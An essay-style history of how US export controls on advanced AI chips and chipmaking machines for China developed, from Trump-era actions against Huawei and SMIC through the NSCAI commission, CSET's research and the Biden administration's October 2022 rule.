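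The listing hurt Huawei less than expected, because it covered only goods shipped from the United States and foreign-made goods if controlled American parts made up more than a quarter of their value. Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture them. TSMC's factories depended on American machines, and Huawei's engineers depended on American design software. But the finished chips were shipped from Taiwan and contained hardly any American parts, so TSMC could keep supplying them. American chip companies with factories abroad could also keep selling Huawei some of their products.

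Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that the episode was "a humbling experience". He said there was a "massive gap" between the pain officials had promised and the pain they inflicted.

In 2020 the administration closed a gap in its restrictions on Huawei with the foreign direct product rule. The rule was originally meant to keep goods made abroad with American know-how, such as aircraft parts, out of an adversary's weapons. In May the Commerce Department rewrote it so that any factory in the world using certain American equipment or software needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August the department extended the rule to those. Nearly every advanced chip factory used American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in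 September. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021.

This was a large extension of American power. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls under Obama, told WIRED that governments had previously used the rule to enforce arms controls they had agreed on together. The United States was now applying it alone, to ordinary goods that "had nothing to do with any AI". He said everybody expected it to be a one-off. Instead it became the model for later controls on Russia and on AI chips for China.

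The rule had one direct effect on AI. TSMC also made Huawei's Ascend chips, which companies could use to train AI models. Cutting off that supply set back China's most promising alternative to Nvidia, although the campaign was aimed at Huawei as a telecoms company.

### SMIC and the Dutch machines

If Huawei could no longer use TSMC, its obvious alternative was the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, citing its links to the Chinese military. But it did not apply the foreign direct product rule to the company, and BIS would normally refuse a licence only for equipment "uniquely required" to make the most advanced chips. Many chipmaking machines can produce both older and newer chips, so SMIC could keep buying much of the equipment it needed.

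The US government had also used criminal law in an earlier attempt to stop a Chinese chipmaker. In 2018 it charged Fujian Jinhua, which makes memory chips, over trade secrets taken from the American company Micron. A judge later found Fujian Jinhua not guilty.

The pressure on the Netherlands probably mattered more than either case. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost about $150 million each. The Dutch government had licensed it in 2018 to ship one to a Chinese customer. Trump's officials could not simply forbid the sale of a Dutch machine, so they lobbied the Dutch government for many months, including when the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch let the licence expire, and ASML never shipped the machine. Without such equipment, a Chinese factory can still make fairly advanced chips, but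 only with older tools, more steps and more waste.

Sullivan singled out this measure when he credited Trump's first team. American officials also learned from it that a willing ally could block a critical input without any new American rule.

### What Trump wanted

It is unclear how fully Trump himself supported all this. Michael Anton, the NSC's spokesman, could not say whether the president had read "every line and every word" of his National Security Strategy, according to press coverage that beSpacific collected. But CSIS's *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves* takes the view that Trump reviewed the text in some depth and changed it. Schadlow, too, insists that the strategy was the president's document and matched his speeches.

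Trump's position matched his administration's national security strategy on trade, but differed in how he treated the rivals it named. Landler and Sanger reported in the New York Times article *Trump's National Security Plan Warns of 'Great Power Competition'* that Trump spoke at the launch of competition with Russia and China but did not mention Russian interference in the 2016 election. He talked instead about a friendly phone call from Vladimir Putin.

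Trump's main concern with China was always the trade deficit, while advisers such as Bolton and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo focused more on security, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That history relies on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had reason to make their predecessors look disorganised, but Trump's handling of ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer, supports it. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to halt most of its business within weeks. Trump then intervened with the department as a favour to Xi, and it lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and new management.

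He did something similar with Huawei. Six weeks after the listing, he met Xi in Japan to revive trade talks and announced that American companies could sell to Huawei again. The Commerce Department kept the listing but granted licences for some sales. The toughest measures came in 2020, after Trump had signed a trade agreement with China and then turned against Beijing over the pandemic. His security advisers had asked for such measures for years, and he seems to have agreed once he had less to gain from negotiating with China.

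Trump's reversals had a strategic drawback because they gave Beijing time to prepare. It had seen in 2018 how easily Washington could cripple a large Chinese company. When ChinaTalk's interviewer asked Chhabra about China's determination to make its own chips, he said that "the shot was fired" with the actions against ZTE and Huawei.

### Did the AI hawks start here?

The hostile view of China and the legal tools clearly date from these years, but the belief that the United States must control the computing power behind advanced AI is harder to find. WIRED concludes that the measures against Huawei, SMIC and ASML's customers "didn't require visions of advanced AI" to make sense in Washington, because worries about the Chinese military, human rights and unfair trade were enough.

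The administration's most direct action against Chinese AI companies was also a response to what they were doing with AI at the time. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and several other leading AI developers on the Entity List because their technology helped the Chinese government watch and detain Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The department made no argument about how capable the companies' models might become.

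The timing makes it unlikely that Trump's officials had AGI in mind, at least for the early measures. The official documents alone can't rule it out, because Biden's officials also cited the military and human rights to justify their 2022 chip controls, and some of them later told WIRED that they had AGI in mind. But researchers at OpenAI published their best-known paper on scaling laws in January 2020, eight months after the Huawei listing and half a year after the Dutch let ASML's licence lapse. Before then, few people outside the leading laboratories had a reason to treat chips as the main ingredient of AI. Even Buchanan, who later made that case for Biden, had other concerns in 2017, when his contribution to the Texas National Security Review roundtable criticised Trump's strategy for neglecting Russian hacking.

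Hausenloy is therefore partly right to trace the hawks to this administration. The officials who planned the later controls knew they were building on its work. Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, told The Wire China that his colleagues had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply, and that Trump's officials had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

Some officials also carried over, including Liza Tobin, who was a China director on the NSC under both Trump and Biden. At early meetings on China in 2021, Biden's appointees told officials that all their work "should continue as it had been", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Biden also kept Trump's tariffs, which he had attacked during the campaign.

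## How did a federal commission and a think tank turn the concern into a plan?

By the end of 2020, the Trump administration had shown that the United States could cut a Chinese company off from advanced chips, but it had not explained why AI in particular called for such measures or which products mattered most. Two institutions worked on those questions between 2019 and 2021: the NSCAI, the commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, a former intelligence official, founded CSET and sat on the commission. The commission relied on CSET's research when it wrote its plan for export controls.

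### Fifteen commissioners

According to NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report, the law that created the commission told its members to recommend ways of developing AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States". They also had to consider research funding, the workforce, foreign competition and the ethics of military AI. They could only advise Congress and the president. They started in spring 2019 and sent Congress proposals as they went, because they thought the technology was moving too fast for them to wait until the final report.

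Congressional committees filled twelve of the fifteen seats, and Trump's defense and commerce secretaries filled the other three, as NSCAI's list of members shows.

| Member | Position | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice-chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
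| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former telecoms regulator | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
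| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| Andy Jassy | Head of Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Founder of CSET | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition official | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
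| Andrew Moore | Head of AI at Google Cloud | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and had already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the Pentagon on technology. Work, his vice-chair on the commission, had accused Google of hypocrisy for abandoning Project Maven. Unlike the Google employees who protested, Schmidt also wanted technology companies to help the Pentagon, so he and Work had little to disagree about.

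Ylli Bajraktari's staff included Chris McGuire. NSCAI's *Staff List* also names dozens of outside contributors, among them Work's former aide Greg Grant and Nadia Schadlow, who had drafted Trump's National Security Strategy. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher who thought Americans were overestimating China, also contributed.

### A think tank with an unusual funder

Matheny had directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He opened CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a very large sum for a new think tank. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

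Open Philanthropy classed the grant under "potential risks from advanced AI" and explained it in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It feared accidents with powerful AI and "emergent" dangers that no single country intends, such as an arms race or a first strike by a government afraid of losing its weapons. It thought national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It took this point from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had written for CNAS, Robert Work's former think tank. The foundation believed that a "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make the dangers much worse, and that officials needed advisers who understood this.

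Matheny suited both worlds. He had worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes meat grown without animals, and the foundation's contacts in defence and intelligence thought well of him. His first hires also had a mix of backgrounds. William Hannas had followed Chinese science for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity.

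The foundation worried that the grant was premature, and that drawing attention to AI and security might bring on regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021, and that August the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million. With a smaller grant in January, that took CSET's total funding to more than $100 million. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's 2022 *Georgetown University* grant, for work on AI and cybersecurity, was $3 million.

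### From computing power to machine tools

CSET's argument for export controls begins with the claim that computing power drives progress in AI. A few companies in allied countries make the machines that produce advanced chips, so governments that control those machines can influence who gets the computing power. CSET's researchers published these steps in roughly reverse order, starting with the machines.

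Buchanan set out the first step in August 2020, in a CSET paper called *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. He explained that modern AI systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Algorithms come from talented people, so immigration and education matter, but a government can't easily keep new algorithms at home because researchers publish many of their ideas. Data can be valuable, but even a large amount may not be useful for a particular task. That left the chips that provide computing power as the easiest of the three ingredients to restrict, which supported the case he made in *Foreign Affairs* that summer.

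Six months earlier, in *Agile Alliances*, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) had surveyed foreign officials and proposed ten projects for America and its allies. Tarun Chhabra, later Buchanan's White House colleague, co-wrote the paper. Most of the projects were mild, such as sharing weather data, but the third was "Exploit hardware chokepoints". The paper showed that chips were China's largest import, worth more than $260 billion a year, one and a half times what it spent on foreign oil. American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies owned all the factories making leading AI chips at scale. Those factories depended on lithography machines, and the Netherlands and Japan dominated that trade.

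The authors wanted China to keep depending on imported AI chips, because a country that must buy its chips has to accept the seller's conditions. They therefore proposed first withholding the machines China would need to make its own. America, Taiwan and South Korea could then agree on terms for selling China the chips.

In April, Khan and Flynn (2020) worked this out in detail in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper for CSET and the Brookings Institution. A leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion, and equipment could account for up to 80% of the construction cost. Companies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world market for that equipment, while China made about 2%. China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC received subsidies worth more than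 40% of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3% at TSMC, Intel and Samsung. But China could not use this money to buy the equipment if nobody would sell it.

Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn's main proposal was that the three governments stop granting licences to sell China lithography machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, a standard that leading factories had reached in 2007. The governments already required licences for such machines but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn calculated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6% as its existing machines wore out. When they gave more weight to advanced chips, they calculated a fall from 3% to 0.2%. They expected the harm to toolmakers to be brief, because the world would want the same number of chips, so other countries would build the missing factories and buy the machines.

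The two researchers also wanted to let companies keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial purposes, and to block sales only to its military and surveillance agencies. If Chinese companies couldn't buy foreign chips, they would buy from SMIC, and their money would help it catch up. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* likewise recommended keeping export controls "as narrow as possible".

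The plan's weak point was its forecast of what China would do next. Khan and Flynn called China's prospects of building its own toolmaking industry "bleak", partly because its national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials by 2017. But China had little reason to spend more while it could still buy most foreign machines, and an embargo would give it a reason.

### Why two groups wanted the same policy

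Defence planners like Robert Work and funders like Open Philanthropy had different fears, but both could support controls on chipmaking machines. The planners wanted to stop China's military from catching up. People worried about catastrophe wanted fewer countries racing to build powerful AI, and some influence over those that did. Flynn had come from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In January 2021 Khan combined the two aims in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*. He recommended policies of denial ("protect") and build-up ("promote") to keep China dependent on imported chips. He added that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could ensure that people developed and used the resulting technologies "safely and ethically".

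That last claim needs more support than the rest, because controlling chips doesn't by itself make democracies careful. The two groups could also disagree about China's response. If an embargo led Beijing to hurry, a defence planner might still be content so long as China stayed behind, but Open Philanthropy would have helped to produce the kind of race it had warned about.

In its account of the grant, the foundation never mentions chips or export controls. The foundation seems to have funded a group whose judgement it trusted, and the group arrived at the policy themselves.

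### What the commission recommended

The commissioners approved their final report on 1 March 2021. In its opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. Schmidt was slightly less pessimistic at the public meeting that day, saying that the United States was ahead but China was catching up, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

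Most of the plan was about building up the government's ability to use AI. The commissioners wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This meant shared data and computing systems, staff who could use them, and new ways of fighting, because good software would not help an army that kept its old tactics. NSCAI's *The Final Report* said intelligence would gain more than any other mission from adopting AI quickly. The commissioners also proposed a new White House council, under the vice-president, to direct technology policy.

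Schmidt and Work thought the shortage of skilled people was the government's biggest obstacle. They proposed a Digital Service Academy that would train civilian technologists as seriously as West Point trains officers, and a reserve of experts who would work for the government part-time. The commission also wanted to make it easier for foreign scientists to stay, partly by giving green cards to everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university.

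The two men warned that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's best chips. They asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip production and $40 billion for AI research, and called the $40 billion a "modest down payment". They also proposed doubling federal spending on non-military AI research each year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.

The commissioners were more cautious about denying China technology. In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), they wrote that export controls on algorithms would probably be useless because so many people already had the algorithms. They also warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would damage American chip companies and might make the country less competitive overall. They preferred to restrict chipmaking machines, and wanted the US, Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse China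 equipment for both extreme ultraviolet lithography and the previous generation, immersion lithography, which prints through a thin layer of water to get finer lines. Khan and Flynn had chosen much the same machines, and the endnotes cite Khan's January 2021 paper.

Finished AI chips faced much looser limits. American companies could keep selling them to China if they certified that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and if they reported the buyers and quantities to BIS every quarter.

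The commission attached a draft executive order. Its first principle was that export controls could not replace investment, because they would only slow competitors down. The commission also wanted the United States to agree on controls with any ally that made the same product, since otherwise American companies would lose sales while China bought elsewhere. The commissioners complained that the Commerce Department had not formally named a single "emerging and foundational" technology more than two years after Congress told it to identify them. A panel of experts meant to advise the department had not met for almost two years.

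### How much of the plan became law

By one estimate, Congress and the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of the commission's recommendations by December 2024. That estimate gives a minor reporting requirement the same weight as a chip subsidy, so it is a weak measure of the commission's influence.

The commissioners did best on chips. In 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and $11 billion for research, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success*. That was more than Schmidt and Work had asked for, although the tax credit for new factories was 25% instead of the 40% the commission wanted. The commission was only partly responsible, because chip companies had lobbied for the money since 2020, and a shortage that stopped car production lines probably persuaded more legislators than any report on AI.

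The United States reached an agreement on chipmaking machines with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Biden's officials had already imposed American controls by then, although the commission had recommended a different order. Washington acted first because Chinese companies were stockpiling equipment and because it wanted to show its allies that it would bear the same costs, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. China never got extreme ultraviolet machines, but Ball (2025) told a House committee that the allies had still not aligned their rules on immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC was still acquiring immersion machines in June 2026.

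The Biden administration went well beyond the plan on AI chips. In October 2022 it stopped the sale of the most powerful chips to China, although the commission had asked only for certificates and sales reports. It also replaced the commission's goal of staying two generations ahead with the goal of the largest possible lead. So the hawks' most famous policy did not come from the NSCAI report, and it went against Khan and Flynn's advice to keep selling chips to ordinary Chinese customers.

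The proposals on people and research mostly failed. Congress never created the Digital Service Academy, and no president set up the council under the vice-president. In 2022 the House voted to exempt foreign scientists with advanced degrees from green card limits, but negotiators left this out of the final CHIPS and Science Act. Research spending stayed far below the commission's figure of $32 billion a year, which a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to reach in May 2024.

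The commission had treated denying technology to rivals as a supplement to building up US capacity, but the government acted more boldly on denial. One reason is that BIS can restrict a chip by issuing a rule, while creating an academy or a new kind of visa requires a majority in Congress.

### Where the people went

When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work and funded it through his family's charity. He modelled it on a project Henry Kissinger ran for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. Bajraktari became its chief executive and brought several of the commission's staff with him. Its advisers included Robert Work, Schadlow and Thornberry, the congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission. Liza Tobin joined after leaving the National Security Council.

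CNAS was another meeting place. In March 2020 it published its own plan for allies to develop and protect technology together, warning that the United States would otherwise "steadily lose ground" to China (CNAS 2020). Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who became CNAS's director of studies, contributed to the NSCAI report.

Several CSET researchers, including Buchanan, Chhabra and Khan, followed Matheny into the Biden administration. Matheny left government in 2022 to run RAND, the research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s. RAND then received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and other emerging technologies.

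Experts in Washington commonly move between think tanks and government, but this network was small, and its members often cited, hired or funded one another. When a commission, a think tank and a group of White House officials all recommended controls on chipmaking machines, they were partly repeating the work of the same few people.

### Who paid, and who gained

Critics complained first about the companies on the commission. Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had seats, and all sold computing services the government would need if it followed the commission's advice. When Defense One asked about bias, Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained from work on the government's relations with the private sector. Chien said that a plan for the whole country needed industry as well as universities and small businesses. Chipmakers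 and makers of chipmaking machines, which stood to lose sales under the proposed controls, had no seats.

The commission also tried to work largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued it in 2019, and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings and records to the public. In its final report, NSCAI described itself as committed to transparency and listed five public meetings and more than 2,500 pages of released documents, but did not mention the lawsuit.

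Schmidt's own investments attracted more attention. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and investment firms connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. He had to declare his interests to the government but not to the public. His spokesperson said that he had followed all the rules. Even if he had, the rules allowed a man with stakes in dozens of AI companies to lead a body that recommended spending tens of billions of dollars on AI. The investments don't prove that he changed any recommendation to suit himself, but public disclosure would have let readers judge for themselves.

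Open Philanthropy drew a different complaint, over its funding of AI policy fellowships. Besides its grants to CSET, it gave Georgetown about $247,000 in 2021 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and a similar sum in 2022. It was also the main early funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which former CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot helped found. Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported critics' fears that these fellows would focus officials on speculative catastrophes rather than on harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. The critics also suspected that the resulting rules would favour established AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

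Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that its donors don't help choose or place fellows. Scientific societies have paid for similar fellowships in Congress since the 1970s, because legislators have little money to hire their own experts. But donors don't need to instruct fellows if the programme attracts people who already share the donors' concerns.

The two sets of critics sometimes described the same investments. In May 2021 Moskovitz and Schmidt, who was still chairman of the commission, both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round.

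## How did the hawks win the argument in the Biden White House?

Joe Biden's election gave the planners at CSET and the NSCAI a chance to carry out their ideas. Several of them joined the White House staff during 2021, where they had to overcome opposition from officials at the Treasury and Commerce departments who wanted China to go on depending on American chips. On 7 October 2022, the administration cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from much of the equipment needed to make them. The hawks won partly because they were drafting the policy and had the national security adviser's support. Biden also found their argument easier to accept than the alternative.

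Most of the testimony comes from the winning side. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment admit that some of the former officials they interviewed may have exaggerated their own importance. The researchers' account of the Treasury's case also relies heavily on one former senior official. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen officials who had served under Biden or Trump, but many spoke anonymously.

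### A team with a head start

Jason Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a post shared between the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Tarun Chhabra ran a new NSC directorate for technology, whose staff also worked for both offices. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Chris McGuire joined the directorate from the NSCAI, and Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan took posts in the same small part of the White House.

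The group had received instructions before Biden took office to start work on controls for chipmaking machines. NSC staff don't need Senate confirmation, so they started their jobs months before many of their counterparts in the departments. BIS, which would have to write the rules, had no confirmed head until the spring of 2022. Some departments complained that the White House was running everything, and former White House officials concede that the process was "NSC-heavy".

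Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was not an AI specialist. In 2019 he and Kurt Campbell, who became Biden's coordinator for Asia, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* for "competition without catastrophe", a long rivalry in which neither country would defeat the other. But he thought Washington had neglected the industries behind American power. At the NSCAI's summit in July 2021, Sullivan recalled that the United States had more than 35% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and had taken this for granted. The new administration's first intelligence briefings also alarmed officials, who concluded that China might overtake the United States technologically by 2030.

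McGuire and Chhabra, working with the NSC's economists, looked for points in the chip supply chain where China could not easily replace a foreign supplier, and for legal powers the government could use to cut off supply. They consulted the Pentagon and, informally, people at the leading AI companies. By the summer of 2021 they had written an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level meeting, approved it. From then on, the departments broadly agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far to go and whether the controls would work.

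The plan first covered chipmaking machines, as CSET's papers and the commission had recommended, and later grew to include finished AI chips. To stop factories outside the United States from supplying China instead, the planners intended to use the foreign direct product rule, which Trump's officials had used against Huawei.

### The case for moving early

The NSC's technology staff assumed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially as developers used more computing power. If so, a restriction that does little harm at "the start of the scaling curve" could do a great deal of harm later.

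An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose American and Chinese developers start with equal computing power behind their best models, and the Americans quadruple theirs every year while controls hold the Chinese to doubling. After one year the Americans have twice as much, which hardly matters, but after five years they have 32 times as much. An official who waits to act until the gap is obviously important will have lost the years in which it was opening.

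Two things weaken this argument. The gap keeps growing only if the controls hold every year, since China could make up for a single bad year. And a large gap in computing power produces a smaller gap in what models can do, because each further improvement takes several times more computing than the last. In an illustration Dario Amodei later used, every tenfold increase in computing power lets a model solve another 20% of important coding tasks. A 32-fold advantage would then raise the share of tasks solved by about 30 percentage points, a large lead but not an overwhelming one.

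The Pentagon had a more immediate reason to support the NSC. It worried that the Chinese military was catching up and wanted to deny it the most advanced processors. The State Department and the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, also supported the NSC. All of them expected the controls to damage relations with Beijing, but the NSC's officials thought slowing China down was worth it. They worked in relative secrecy so that China would not realise "the magnitude of what [they] were doing".

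### The case for keeping China dependent

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, led the opposition, with support from the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative. They distrusted Beijing, which they thought had a long record of stealing intellectual property and breaking its word, but they doubted that anyone could slow China's technological development for long.

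According to the former Treasury official whom the Carnegie Endowment interviewed, they wanted China to build its AI on American hardware for as long as possible, so that Washington would have some leverage in negotiations with Beijing about AI. If the United States cut off the supply, Beijing would put more effort into making its own chips. China might end up almost as capable as it would have been with American chips, but no longer dependent on anything the United States could withhold.

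Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. In December 2024 she still called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", although her department had already issued several rounds of controls.

Economists made this argument, and Khan had made a version of it in his 2020 paper with Carrick Flynn. But he now worked for the side that wanted to stop the sales.

The hawks replied that Beijing had already decided to end its dependence. In his interview with ChinaTalk, Chhabra summed up China's industrial policy as "buy it until you can make it". Once Chinese companies can make a product, he said, the government pushes out the American supplier and subsidises the Chinese companies to take over the supplier's foreign customers. He challenged anyone to name an industry in which keeping China "addicted" to foreign technology had worked. Biden's team also argued that continued sales would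 help the Chinese military and Chinese hackers develop AI faster.

Like the Treasury, Chhabra thought China would eventually make its own advanced chips, and he saw "next to no likelihood" of stopping it. He focused on what China could do in the meantime, and he expected AI to become far more powerful during those years. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry, as the Treasury did, about the position in ten or fifteen years.

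In their reply, the hawks also did not address a difference between the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Beijing was subsidising chipmakers well before 2022, but China's internet companies preferred to buy from Nvidia. A ban would force them to buy from Chinese chipmakers. The hawks' solution was to withhold chipmaking machines as well, so that SMIC could not make enough good chips however many orders it received. That could work only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperated.

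The Treasury's position had its own weakness. Dependence gives a government leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply at some point, and growing trade makes that harder. Nvidia earned 21% of its revenue in China in 2022, and it fought the controls so hard that one NSC official described a "scorched-earth campaign". If the government had waited several years, Nvidia would probably have had more sales to defend. The company warned that the controls would do terrible damage to the American chip industry, but this was doubtful because customers elsewhere wanted more advanced chips than the world's factories could make. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", and might have had more say over where the line went if it had accepted one.

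The position of the American makers of chipmaking machines is less clear. The Carnegie Endowment describes them as fairly supportive because they depended less on China. But after the rule appeared, the three largest (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent Congress and federal agencies many letters complaining that they were losing ground to foreign rivals. They may have cooperated at first because they hoped for a narrower rule.

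### Biden's decision

The first version of the plan was ready by late 2021, as Russian troops were gathering on Ukraine's border. At a Christmas party that year, Sullivan asked why the government should not use the foreign direct product rule on Russia too, if it was planning to use it on China. It did so as soon as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Biden's first large-scale use of the rule was therefore against Russia, although his chip planners had meant it for China.

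The China controls took another eight months. The Wire China reports that Biden had approved them by early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment describes senior officials deliberating until the autumn. Both accounts could be right if Biden approved the idea and the departments kept arguing about its limits. American diplomats were also trying to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese to join.

Former officials say Biden thought it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. He also tended to see the world as divided between two great powers, which a senior official attributed to his growing up during the Cold War. His instructions on the controls were to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical", but four people remembered a blunter instruction to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally.

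The Treasury was asking Biden to keep selling a rival something with military uses, in return for leverage that a later president might or might not use. That would have been hard to defend in public, especially when Republicans in Congress wanted stricter controls. Biden chose the controls, but their opponents' resistance delayed the rule and made the first version more cautious. Officials planned to revise it every year as chips improved.

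On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. China fired missiles into the sea around the island, and almost 200 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone over the next week. One American official said this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. Beijing also broke off talks with Washington on climate and military matters, which weakened the case for delaying the rule to preserve good relations.

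Pelosi's visit probably affected the date more than the decision. Officials already wanted to act quickly, before Chinese companies could get the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip, which was about to enter full production. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 or the older A100 to China. The restriction became public within a week, and according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the government then faced weeks of criticism and confusion because nobody outside it had seen the rest of the policy.

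### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan gave the first public explanation in a speech on 16 September. He said the United States would no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but would seek the largest possible lead. He was speaking at a summit of Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, although Schmidt's commission had recommended the old aim.

The main reason for the change was that a developer who can't buy the newest chip can often get the same computing power by connecting several older ones. An air force can't combine three old jets into a modern stealth fighter in this way. The H100 does AI calculations about three times as fast as the A100, which Nvidia had released two years earlier. On paper, three A100s can replace one H100, although they use about 70% more electricity. A country two generations behind would need even more chips, but a rich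 government might be willing to pay for them.

Chips lose some of their computing power when thousands of them have to exchange data. The NSC tended to ignore this loss. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire said that when he worked on the problem there in 2024, the operating assumption was that combining chips caused no loss. Any loss was hard to model, and he thought China could probably overcome it. Like Robert Work's advice to assume that America is losing, this assumption is cautious, but it makes China look stronger than it is and so favours tighter controls.

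Chhabra also gave ChinaTalk a historical reason. The idea of staying two generations ahead became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great enemy. During the Cold War, the Western governments that coordinated their export bans through a committee called CoCom did not aim to keep the Soviets just two generations behind. Chhabra believed China was preparing to fight the United States, so he thought the more relaxed standard was out of date.

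Sullivan also changed what export controls were for. He told the summit that they could be "more than just a preventative tool", and that they could harm an adversary and gradually weaken its forces. He pointed to Russia, where sanctions had supposedly forced arms makers to use chips from dishwashers. But this was a poor guide to what would happen in China, because Russia had hardly any advanced chip industry, while China had a large one and far more money to spend on improving it.

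In October, days after the rule came out, Sullivan began publicly describing the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence". The metaphor fits advanced chips less well than it fits a short list of specialised technologies, because the same chip can train a weapons system, a translation program or a model that designs medicines. The Diplomat's *Bargaining Chips* (2022) concluded that Washington was moving away from the small yard. Similarly, Emily Kilcrease of CNAS, a former American trade official, told Palmer (2023), in *‘An Act of War’*, that the areas in which the government had decided China should not advance "happen to be the areas that will power future economic growth".

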